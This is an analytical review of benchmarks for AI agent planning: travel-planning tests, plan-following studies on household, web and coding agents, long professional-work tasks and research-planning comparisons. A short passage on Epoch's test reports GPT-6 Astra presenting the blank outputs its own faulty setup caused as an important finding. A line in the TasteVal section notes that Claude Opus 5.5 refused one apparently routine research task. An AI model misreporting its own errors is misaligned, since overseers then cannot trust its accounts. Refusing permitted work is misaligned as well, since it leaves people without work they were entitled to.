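TREK's task is easier than the puzzles in the previous section, so the high refusal rate is not clear evidence of a big advance on the older models tested there, which rarely recognised an impossible puzzle. TREK's instructions list the three possible reasons for refusing and require the agent to look up a hotel by name before declaring it missing. One search that returns no flight is enough to establish that a route is missing.

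TREK's test for invented entries also rejects real places that are missing from its database. A plan by Amazon's Nova-Pro failed because it included Hagia Sophia in Istanbul and the White Tower in Thessaloniki, neither of which is in the database. The agent had broken its instructions to use only the database, but a traveller following the plan would have found both buildings.

### From a traveller type to a list of needs

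One TREK request is for a three-day round trip from Addis Ababa to Fort-de-France, Martinique, with two hotel rooms and a budget of $8,400. The traveller is disabled and interested in food and photography. The database has no direct flight between the two cities and the rules forbid connections, so the agent should refuse and name the missing route.

Suppose the flight existed. The request would then state three of TREK's 13 traveller types: "disabled traveller", "foodie" and "photography". It would not mention ramps or restaurants. The checker gets those from a fixed table, which for these types requires the following:

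| Traveller type | The hotel needs | An attraction needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled traveller | An accessible entrance, a ramp or lift, an adapted room or bathroom, or Braille signs | A ramp, a lift, wheelchair rental or accessible toilets |
| Foodie | A restaurant rating of at least 4.0 | A food market or tasting tour |
| Photography | A scenic room, a sunrise wake-up call or a photography package | A photo spot, a guided photo tour or a charging station |

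Where a cell lists several features, any one of them is enough to pass. The checker takes the best match among the hotels and attractions the agent has booked in each city. One attraction could therefore provide the ramp and another the food market, but if the group stays in a single hotel, that hotel has to pass all three tests in its column.

This makes six tests for a stay in one city, and a second city would add six more. If the tests were independent, an agent that passed each one 95% of the time would pass all twelve only about 54% of the time. Part of the 53.7% failure rate may therefore come from the number of tests, even if the agent passes most of them.

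### Does a failed test mean a bad plan?

With a fixed table, every agent faces the same rules, anyone can rerun the scoring and get the same answer, and critics can inspect the table and dispute it. A panel of 15 researchers and travel professionals also gave the reference plans an average of 4.25 out of 5 for realism and for whether a traveller could follow them.

But the agents never see TREK's table. They are told that the traveller's type is a requirement and that they should work out which features it calls for. An agent might sensibly book a photographer a hotel with a rooftop lounge, but the table lists rooftop lounges under "nightlife enthusiast". The plan fails unless the hotel also has a scenic room, a sunrise call or a photography package. A food lover's hotel with a restaurant rated 3.9 also fails, because of a threshold the agent was never told about.

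The table can also be too lenient. A hotel with Braille signs but no ramp passes the test for any disabled traveller, including one who uses a wheelchair.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They cite surveys and industry reports to show that each type of traveller exists and has the broad concern attributed to it, but say this evidence does not establish the particular list of features. They chose features that a program could check.

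For travel times, by comparison, the agents could look up the exact rule. GPT-5.6 failed that test 13.3% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the rule it had to guess. Some of that difference must reflect what the agent knew rather than how well it planned, but it is hard to say how much, because an agent may not follow a rule even when it can look it up. Qwen3-Next-80B looked up travel times on 95.6% of its tasks and still failed the travel-time test on 93.8%.

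Stronger agents did better on implied needs, with failure rates falling from 91.2% for the weakest to 53.7% for GPT-5.6. They may have searched more carefully, or guessed better what the hotel trade considers suitable for each type of guest. Repeating the test after showing the agents the table would help separate these explanations, as would asking disabled travellers, photographers and others to rate the failed plans. Qi and colleagues did neither, and leave human ratings to future work.

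A breakdown by traveller type would help too, because some failures are much harder to excuse than others. An agent that books a disabled traveller into a hotel with no accessible entrance, ramp, lift, adapted room or Braille signs has planned badly by any standard. Failing to arrange a sunrise wake-up call for a photographer matters less, because the photographer can set an alarm. The 46.2% therefore measures precisely how often GPT-5.6 satisfied TREK's rules, but much less precisely how often a traveller would have been happy.

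TREK also covers only part of what people leave unsaid. The request names the traveller's type, so an agent does not have to infer it from a remark such as "my grandmother struggles with stairs". The agent booking the Berlin trip could not have learned from any table of types that its user wanted to sleep at home on Thursday night.

The scores are for models from mid-2026. TREK included no Claude models because Anthropic blocks access from where the researchers ran the test. Qi and colleagues treat 46.2% as a lower bound on what the best agents could do.

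### Nearly right plans for shopping, staffing and scheduling

Other tests show the same gap between meeting most requirements and meeting all of them, even when the request states every one. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 trips in Chinese cities, in both Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In the shopping tasks, the agent has to fill a basket with the right products at the lowest total price, which may mean choosing a more expensive item. For example, if the rest of the basket costs £50 and a coupon takes £10 off orders over £100, a £52 pair of shoes gives a lower total than a £48 pair.

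Zhao and colleagues' PlanningBench has 467 problems of more than 30 types, including work shifts, hiring, student groups and power supply. The prompt contains all the information the model needs.

| Test | Best model | Average partial score | Tasks completely right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepPlanning, trips | GPT-5.2 | 85.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepPlanning, shopping | GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 54.2% |
| PlanningBench | GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 63.2% |
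| WorldTravel, details given as text | GPT-5.2 | 78.1% | 32.7% |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 got 35.0% of trips completely right. On average, it passed the practical checks in 88.5% of eight areas, such as opening hours, timing and costs, and it met all the traveller's personal requests on 83.3% of trips. If failures in these nine respects were independent, at most 31% of trips would be completely right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to combine individually correct actions into a coherent whole, but the low total does not by itself show this.

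The error analysis is better evidence. It covered 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, and the most common problems concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of products and coupons. The agent also overlooked limits that it could only discover by searching, for instance by booking a flight for four people when only two seats were left. Sometimes it found the right fact but copied it wrongly, so that a price of ¥100 became ¥150 in the itinerary.

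Agents that reasoned more and searched more tended to get better results. In DeepPlanning, GPT-5.2 got 0.4% of trips completely right with its reasoning mode off and 35.0% at the highest setting. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 6.7% to 22.7%. In TREK, the reasoning model Kimi-K2-Thinking did worse than Kimi-K2.5, but those are different versions of Kimi, so DeepPlanning's comparison between settings of the same model is fairer. GPT-5.2 made about 224 tool calls per trip in DeepPlanning, while TREK limited its agents to 15 searches, which may have left them little room to look for a better hotel.

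PlanningBench suggests that missing information is only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 got more than a third of the tasks wrong even though it had all the facts. Zhao and colleagues attributed 65.5% of its failures to wrong calculations or assignments, such as giving a shift to someone who was not free, and another 15.1% to leaving out a requirement. On problems with 15 or more items to check, its success rate was 40.0%.

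Those figures depend on a language model, GPT-oss-120b, which compared each answer with a checklist. If the model wrongly rejected 2% of correct items, for example, it would reject about 18% of perfect plans when the checklist has ten items. The true rate of complete success could therefore be higher than 63.2%, or lower if the model missed mistakes.

A single failure can also matter more in one test than in another. Each of DeepPlanning's shopping tasks has exactly one correct basket, so an agent fails whether it overspends by a pound or buys the wrong shoes. An itinerary that needs four seats on a flight with two available is unusable.

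### Whether asking the traveller helps

A human travel agent who was unsure what a photographer wanted from a hotel would ask. TREK's instructions require the language-model agent to make every decision itself and never ask the user anything.

In GroupTravelBench, by contrast, agents have to ask travellers what they want. Cheng and colleagues created 650 trips within China for groups of two to six, including couples, families with grandparents and university roommates. A language model plays each traveller and has a private list of preferences, ranging from things the traveller insists on to things they refuse. The travellers begin by mentioning one to three preferences each. After that they volunteer no more, but they answer questions and object if someone goes against a strong preference. The agent can also ask one of them to compromise.

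DeepSeek-V4-Pro discovered 64.0% of people's preferences, while none of the other eight models discovered more than 31.0%. GPT-5.1 reached 31.0%, even though a language-model judge rated its questions and handling of conflicts almost as highly as DeepSeek's. This suggests that an agent can handle a conversation well and still miss most of what the traveller wants.

Learning more of the traveller's preferences did not produce workable plans. Only 8.0% of DeepSeek's itineraries passed all nine validity checks, which cover matters such as transport, hotel nights, opening hours and complete costs. The highest rate was 12.0%, from Qwen3.5-Plus, which had recovered 30.0% of the preferences. Cheng and colleagues score satisfaction by awarding points for each preference an itinerary satisfies and deducting points for violations. DeepSeek averaged 10.47 points per traveller, only slightly more than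 Qwen3.6-Max's 9.66, although it had recovered about twice as many preferences. The models differ in planning ability, so this comparison is weak evidence of how much the same model would gain from better answers.

The lists contain nearly 63,000 preferences, or about 97 per trip, but the conversation lasts at most 25 rounds, and no real family would answer 97 questions. An agent therefore has to work out which preferences would change the plan and ask about those.

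An earlier test by some of the same researchers used real requests to Amap, a Chinese map service. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, ran each request six times with two leading models. If the models asked the user something in every run, the request went into a set of 500 that require questions. A second set held 500 requests that the models could usually handle alone. A language model then graded the agents' work on both sets.

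DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 83 out of 100 both on requests it could handle alone and on requests that required asking questions, while Qwen-Plus scored 82.6 on the first set and only 62.6 on the second. Some models are clearly better than others at holding a useful conversation. But the two sets contain different requests, and those that required questions also tended to need more searches, so the scores do not show whether asking improved the plans.

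To find out, researchers would need to have the same agent plan the same trips with and without permission to ask the traveller questions. TREK would suit this well, because a simulated traveller could answer from the table of needs. GPT-5.6 scored 46.2%, and 86.3% of its plans were physically feasible, so perfect answers about the traveller's needs could raise its score to 86.3% at most, unless they also improved its timetables.

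Asking the traveller about her preferences can help less in DeepPlanning, where the requests already state them. GPT-5.2 met all the personal requests on 83.3% of trips but got only 35.0% of trips completely right. Even if it had met every personal request, no more than 52% could have been completely right, because the rest had practical faults. Asking about preferences would not correct a practical fault such as a visit that starts after closing time.

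Simulated travellers also have a full list of preferences from the start, whereas the woman going to Berlin had to see the options before she knew some of hers. In GroupTravelBench, the conversation ends as soon as the agent submits a plan that looks valid, so nobody can react to a draft. Real travellers may find it easier to change a plan they can see than to answer questions about one that does not yet exist, a possibility that later sections examine.

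## Web, household and coding tasks: whether agents follow the plans they write

Correcting an agent's plan achieves little if the agent then does something else. In September 2026, Oota and colleagues measured how often agents depart from their own plans on household, web and coding tasks. Each agent wrote a plan, then worked step by step with the plan in view. On most of the tests, fewer than half of the runs carried out every planned step in order. Some departures may have been sensible, since an agent writes its plan before it has seen much of the problem.

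The study used three open models: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All three are small or mid-sized, so the strongest models of late 2026 may follow their plans more closely.

### Three conditions and four planning modes

Each model worked under three conditions. In one, it acted step by step with no plan. In another, it wrote a plan, which a step-by-step agent then received as text. In the third condition, the model chose a planning mode, and a program built for that mode controlled the order of the work. The four modes were:

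- Predefined: plan-then-execute, with no changes once the work starts.
- Sequential: the agent carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the steps that remain.
- Hierarchical: a coordinating model divides the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers.
- Search: the model writes up to four rival plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a language-model judge picks the best attempt.

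The tasks came from four existing benchmarks. ALFWorld has 134 household chores in a simulated home that the agent explores through text commands. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve using websites. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports from public software projects, and the agent must fix the code. Agents could take at most 24 actions per attempt.

A program checked whether each step-by-step agent had followed its written plan. It ignored any part of the plan that named no action and tried to match each remaining step to something the agent did. A run passed only if all these steps had matches in the planned order, but the agent could take extra actions in between. In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it at the sink and put it in the coffee machine. It visited two countertops before it picked up a mug, which the rule allowed.

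The percentages below are rough because it is not always obvious whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. Allowing for chance, their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the program agreed with each of them about as well (0.31 and 0.34).

### How often agents kept to the declared order

The table gives the share of runs that passed, from the lowest-scoring of the three models to the highest.

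| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

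The study's abstract gives 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but the full results range from 12% (Gemma on SWE-bench) to 68% (DeepSeek on WebArena). Some groups with long plans contain very few runs.

Part of the decline with length comes from the all-or-nothing rule, because a longer plan has more steps to miss. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek fully followed 39% of its four- and five-step plans, as expected if it carried out each step about 81% of the time. At that rate, it would fully follow about 26% of plans with six or seven steps and 15% of those with eight to ten. The actual figures were 31% and 10%, so length alone could explain most of the decline.

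On household tasks, Gemma followed 50% of its plans with four or five steps, but only 5% of those with six or seven. The same calculation predicts 36% for the longer plans, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. The longer plans may have been for harder chores, or may have included more steps that turned out to be unnecessary.

### A run that left its plan

In one ALFWorld run, the agent planned to heat a tomato in the microwave and put it in the bin. It didn't know where the tomato was, so it wrote one plan for finding it in the fridge and another for finding it on the countertop.

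The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took the tomato. It put the tomato in the microwave and gave the command to heat it. Over the next eight actions it closed, opened and examined the microwave, used it twice, and checked what it was carrying. It then took the tomato out, gave the heating command again and examined the tomato. The published list ends there, after 20 actions, and the agent never went to the bin.

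Moving from the fridge to the countertop was sensible, and the agent had planned for it. Leaving out the bin was a fault, because nothing else the agent did achieved the same purpose. The repeated attempts at the microwave didn't break the rule about order, but they used up much of the 24-action limit and left little room for the rest of the plan.

It makes sense for an agent to depart from its plan when it has learned something the plan did not allow for, and either achieves the skipped step's purpose in another way or no longer needs to. Oota's rule cannot take that purpose into account. Suppose a plan includes looking in a drawer for the pepper shaker, but the agent sees the shaker on the counter as it walks in. If it skips the drawer, it fails the test even though it has saved time.

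Plan completion is also a poor predictor of success. In the sequential mode on ALFWorld, DeepSeek completed every step of every plan but achieved the goal in only 63% of tasks. In the hierarchical mode, it completed the full plan in 37% of tasks and achieved the goal in 84%. Hierarchical plans averaged 13 small steps, compared with four in the sequential mode, and many of them were evidently unnecessary.

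Reading the plans would not have helped much in predicting failure either. A language model scored each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84 both in the sequential mode and when a step-by-step agent received the plan as text, but 64% of the scored runs succeeded in the first case and 48% in the second. Across individual tasks, the correlation between a plan's score and success never exceeded 0.18. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which would weaken any correlation but also made the scores of little use for predicting failure.

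### What enforcement added

Oota and colleagues' headline result is that matching the program to the plan raised success from 0.48 to 0.92 on household tasks and from 0.36 to 0.44 on coding. Both figures are for DeepSeek, and both use whichever mode did best on that benchmark. The full results for the same model are less uniform:

| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tasks solved | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena | Mind2Web |
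| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% | 5.8% |
| Plan given as text | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% | 3.8% |
| Enforced: predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% | 4.8% |
| Enforced: sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% | 5.3% |
| Enforced: hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% | 4.1% |
| Enforced: search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 5.7% |
| Enforced: the model's own choice of mode | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% | 5.1% |

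Giving the agent a plan as text made little difference, and on two of the four benchmarks the agent did slightly worse than with no plan. Holding DeepSeek to a fixed plan helped a little on household tasks, made almost no difference on coding and lowered its WebArena score by ten percentage points. The large gains came from the hierarchical and search modes, which also break the task into smaller pieces or try several approaches. For a weaker model, however, a fixed order may help a lot by itself. Gemma solved 15% of the household tasks with the plan as text and 52% when it had to follow a predefined plan.

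The 0.92 also comes from the search mode, which made three or four attempts at each household task. To test how much the extra attempts mattered, Oota and colleagues gave agents with no plan three attempts and used the same judge to choose among them. Search still did better on ALFWorld, by 12 to 38 percentage points depending on the model. But search depends on being able to start again, which an agent can do when heating a simulated tomato but not after buying a non-refundable ticket. The hierarchical mode's 84% is a better guide to what one attempt can achieve.

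In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, letting the model choose its own mode worked less well than using the single best mode for every task. The exception was Gemma on WebArena. Randomly shuffling each model's choices among the tasks left the success rate about the same. The models preferred some modes overall, but showed no reliable sign of matching the mode to the task. Showing them examples of tasks paired with suitable modes raised DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld by up to 16 points, but helped by no more than about five points elsewhere.

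Choosing modes better may add little. DeepSeek would have solved 95% of the household tasks if it had always picked a mode that worked when one existed, while three attempts in the hierarchical mode solved 96%. For these tasks, a developer could instead test the modes, pick the best for each environment and allow retries where they do no harm.

### Coding agents that follow someone else's plan

Oota's agents wrote their own plans, but in most coding tools the developers put a standard plan into the agent's instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and test the fix.

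Their score gives partial credit. It is the cube root of the product of three fractions, which measure how many of the plan's phases appear, how many first appear in the right order, and how far the agent avoids phases outside the plan. In one run, the agent read the code, edited it and submitted a fix that did not work, without reproducing the bug or testing the fix. It completed two of the four phases, in the right order, and added no others, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

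Skipping a phase was sometimes reasonable. GPT-5 mini often went straight from reading to fixing when a bug was easy, and followed the plan more closely when the bug was hard. As a result, it followed the plan slightly more closely on the bugs it failed to fix, although the difference could be due to chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, following the plan more closely was clearly associated with success. Such comparisons can't show that following the plan caused the success, so Liu and colleagues also changed the plan.

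All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, although it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently help an agent that only loosely follows it. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, between 11 and 34 of the 497 in the main test. Repeated runs suggested that many of these were luck and reduced the count to between 4 and 16 per model. In those cases, the plan had called for reproducing the bug first, and the model had written a faulty test and then kept changing the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model went directly to a correct fix. Liu and colleagues warn that it may have seen the published fix in training, so these successes may not reflect good judgement.

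GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase, as if they treated the omission as an instruction to skip it. Some of DeepSeek-R1's losses occurred because it formatted its tool calls incorrectly, which happened in 349 of its runs without that phase. But the results for the other models suggest that a person who deletes a step from a plan because it seems obvious may stop the agent from doing it.

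Adding steps to a plan did not reliably help either. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan included running the project's existing tests first, probably because their long output distracted it from the bug. When Devstral-small was instructed to fix the code before reproducing the bug, it usually still reproduced the bug first.

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the simplest and most useful change the researchers tried. All four models fixed more bugs with it. As a run gets longer, files and error messages accumulate and compete with the original plan for the model's attention. Repeating the plan puts it back among the most recent text. This takes much less work than building a separate program for each planning mode, but the agent can still depart from the plan.

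That freedom is a problem when a person has approved the plan. If the woman travelling to Berlin adds a step to check the baggage rules, an agent that skips it has undone her correction, even if skipping it saves time. She probably wouldn't mind if the agent searched a second airline's site, but she would want to know before it booked a flight using a different airport. Neither study's score separates changes to the plan that a user would accept from those that need her consent.

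### Errors in carrying out a correct plan

To isolate execution errors, Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and all the facts they needed. In their artificial task, the model has a table that gives a number for each word. On each turn, it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were perfect on the first turn. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models became more likely to make mistakes when the text already contained their own mistakes. Larger models still showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering did not.

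For models with this weakness, correcting an early error could repair the result and may also make later errors less likely. The second benefit probably depends on removing the error from the text the model reads, not just adding a correction below it. However, looking up and adding numbers is far simpler than office work, and a reasoning model that does it well may still misread a contract or choose the wrong spreadsheet.

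### Long work tasks in late 2026

The strongest models still fail most of the demanding tests of professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November on tasks that staff do at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general capability. None of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

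In an earlier round, in October, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered graphic, while a human designer made a simple one.

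The average excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch has now partly automated that job. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, its average will understate how much of the work models can take over.

In *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) set longer tasks, written by healthcare and finance professionals from their own fields. The researchers estimate that a professional would need about 14 hours for a typical healthcare task and 17 for a typical finance task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 30 model configurations, passed 24.7% of its healthcare attempts and 23.9% of its finance attempts. The median configuration passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

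An attempt passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which typically has about 50 items. An agent with an independent 97% chance of meeting each item would pass only about a fifth to a quarter of its attempts. Opus 5.5's work may therefore be much closer to complete than its pass rate suggests. But one wrong input can still make an almost complete valuation wrong, and the client may have no easy way to find the error.

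The widest test is *Agents' Last Exam*, from the University of California, Berkeley. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) worked with more than 250 experts to collect its 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The experts submitted projects they had already completed, many of which had taken days or weeks. An agent gets the input files and professional software on a virtual computer, and a program compares its work with a reference or checklist that the agent cannot see. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

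The best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, passed less than half of the easiest group of tasks and under 10% of the hardest. The main systems averaged below 1% on the hardest group. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), a press report from July, reports that Codex passed 26.2% of tasks overall and 8.6% of the hardest group, and that all systems averaged 2.6% on that group. The benchmark keeps growing, so the two averages may come from different versions.

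GPT-5.5 is several releases old, and newer models would probably do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Ability also varies by field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 professional tasks in late November, but judged it bad at software engineering.

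These tests grade the finished work, so their scores don't show whether an agent planned badly, didn't follow its plan or made a mistake along the way. Individual failures are more informative. Finley and colleagues describe agents that accepted a premise in the request even though the files contradicted it, and others that used a wrong input throughout an otherwise consistent analysis. In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

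Following the plan more closely would not have prevented any of these failures. A person who knew the files could have spotted the false premise before the work began. The missing answers appeared only once the experiment was running, so someone would have had to look at the results and ask why so many were blank.

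## Research plans: how models' choices compare with experts' when the work is done

Feng and colleagues, who built the Cocoa editor, argue that language models may stay weak at planning in fields that depend on tacit knowledge, such as scientific research. Experts have this knowledge but rarely write it down. For example, people who have run many experiments learn to suspect the set-up when a fifth of the answers come back blank. Feng and colleagues point out that tacit knowledge is scarce in the text that models learn from, and that there is no correct procedure to check a plan against. Larger models alone may not solve either problem.

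A model can learn a skill by imitating people who have it, or by trying things and finding out which ones work. Research planning is hard to learn either way. Published papers are a poor guide for imitation because they seldom describe the experiments the team gave up on, or why. Trial and error requires finding out whether each attempt worked. The checker VAL can check a block-stacking plan almost at once, but a research plan can take months to carry out, and if it fails, the cause may be a bad idea, careless work or bad luck. A model could therefore learn to write plans that read like a good researcher's without learning which plans work.

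If the argument is right, models' research plans should look better before they are carried out than after, and they should improve slowly even while models get much better at puzzles and code. The first prediction held for a model from 2024, but the second has since failed, at least for research with a measurable result.

### The same ideas before and after the work

In an earlier study, expert reviewers rated a model's research ideas above those of human experts, but nobody had tried the ideas out. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one of these ideas each. Nineteen ideas came from experts and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All proposed new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, factual accuracy and safety.

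The researchers chose a topic, and the team gave them an idea at random without revealing where it came from. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

| Mean score, 1–10 | Experts' ideas, on paper | Experts' ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, on paper | Model's ideas, carried out |
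| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The model's ideas dropped more in score than the experts' on all four measures, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The experts' ideas had higher final scores, but with only 43 projects that lead could be due to chance. The lead is statistically significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but the four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. It is safe to conclude that the model's ideas lost their lead, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

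Poor execution does not seem to be the reason. Reviewers gave both groups almost identical marks for code quality and for how closely the project followed the original idea. However, people working on the experts' ideas spent more time, 113 hours compared with 94.

### What reviewers had missed

Reviewers reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea from the model would be exciting enough to publish if experiments showed significant improvements. Once results existed, reviewers based their scores largely on them. One reviewer of a finished project pointed out that "Empathetic Cascading Networks", a method the model had proposed, did little better than a basic prompt for empathy.

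Reviewers of the finished work also noticed problems that they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that might not work elsewhere. One project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, although well-known benchmarks existed. A careful reader might have found some of these faults in the proposal, but they were much easier to see after the experiment.

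The model also misjudged what one person could do in three months. For instance, it proposed that native speakers of several languages rate a system's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language-model judge instead, to save time and money. A later reviewer complained that without human ratings it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved. Researchers replaced human evaluations in this way for six of the model's ideas and none of the experts'. This looks like a gap in tacit knowledge, since researchers learn what is feasible in a small project mostly by running one. But these replacements explain little of the overall result, because the scores of the model's ideas still fell significantly further than the experts' when Si and colleagues left those six out.

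Nearly all the ideas could be carried out. Only one was too vague to execute without inventing the method, and the team excluded it. Many of the others didn't deliver the benefit they promised, which was hard to tell from reading them. Experts in the field rated both the written ideas and the finished projects, and the two sets of scores were mostly weakly correlated. Among the model's ideas, proposals rated as more exciting tended to become projects rated as less exciting. Ratings of written plans also barely predicted success in Oota's tests of household and coding agents, but a language model gave those ratings.

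### Letting the model see the results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. Some of the same researchers have tested whether models propose better ideas when they can see the results of earlier ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, writes the code for each and runs the experiments. The results go into the prompt for the next batch, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

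One task was to train a small model to solve maths problems within a fixed time. The starting method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the search found one that reached 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment reached 68.8%. The other task was to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes. The second result is a better measure of the distance from the best human work, because a public speed record is a much harder contest than a class assignment.

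GPT-5 found a better method when it could build on earlier results than when it produced the same number of ideas in one large batch. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better methods in later rounds. The team also used the results to train a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B. Its average idea improved but its best did not, because it settled on a few ideas that were easy to code.

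### Choosing experiments against 24 experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares models with experts on the experiments they choose. The model or expert, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it and reports what happened without offering advice, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill should not affect the comparison. It is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model.

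The eight tasks are all in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they describe one unused task. The Researcher must select 500 million tokens of training text from a pool about ten times that size, which consists of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good-quality text in each language, with all nine weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. The Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how to filter out menus, spam and machine translation in every language.

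The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for comparison. Each attempt, by an expert or a model, could use up to 40 hours on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU).

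The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much GPU time two attempts need to reach the same score. Suppose the model and the expert each use 40 GPU-hours. If the model finishes ahead and first passed the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes behind and the expert first passed the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. For models far from the experts' level, they make the comparison through other models and convert the result.

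| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.02–0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

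Claude Opus 5.5 was therefore 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the models did much better on some than on others. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but its multiplier is almost the same (2.25) when the experts' scores cover only the other seven.

The comparison is strict on models because it compares a model's average over six runs with the best of two or more experts. But the set-up may have held the experts back. A monitor rejects descriptions that leave too much for the coding agent to decide, and it rejected about six per expert attempt but only one for every two attempts by Opus 5.5. However, rejections used no GPU time, and experts had far fewer of them as they got used to the system.

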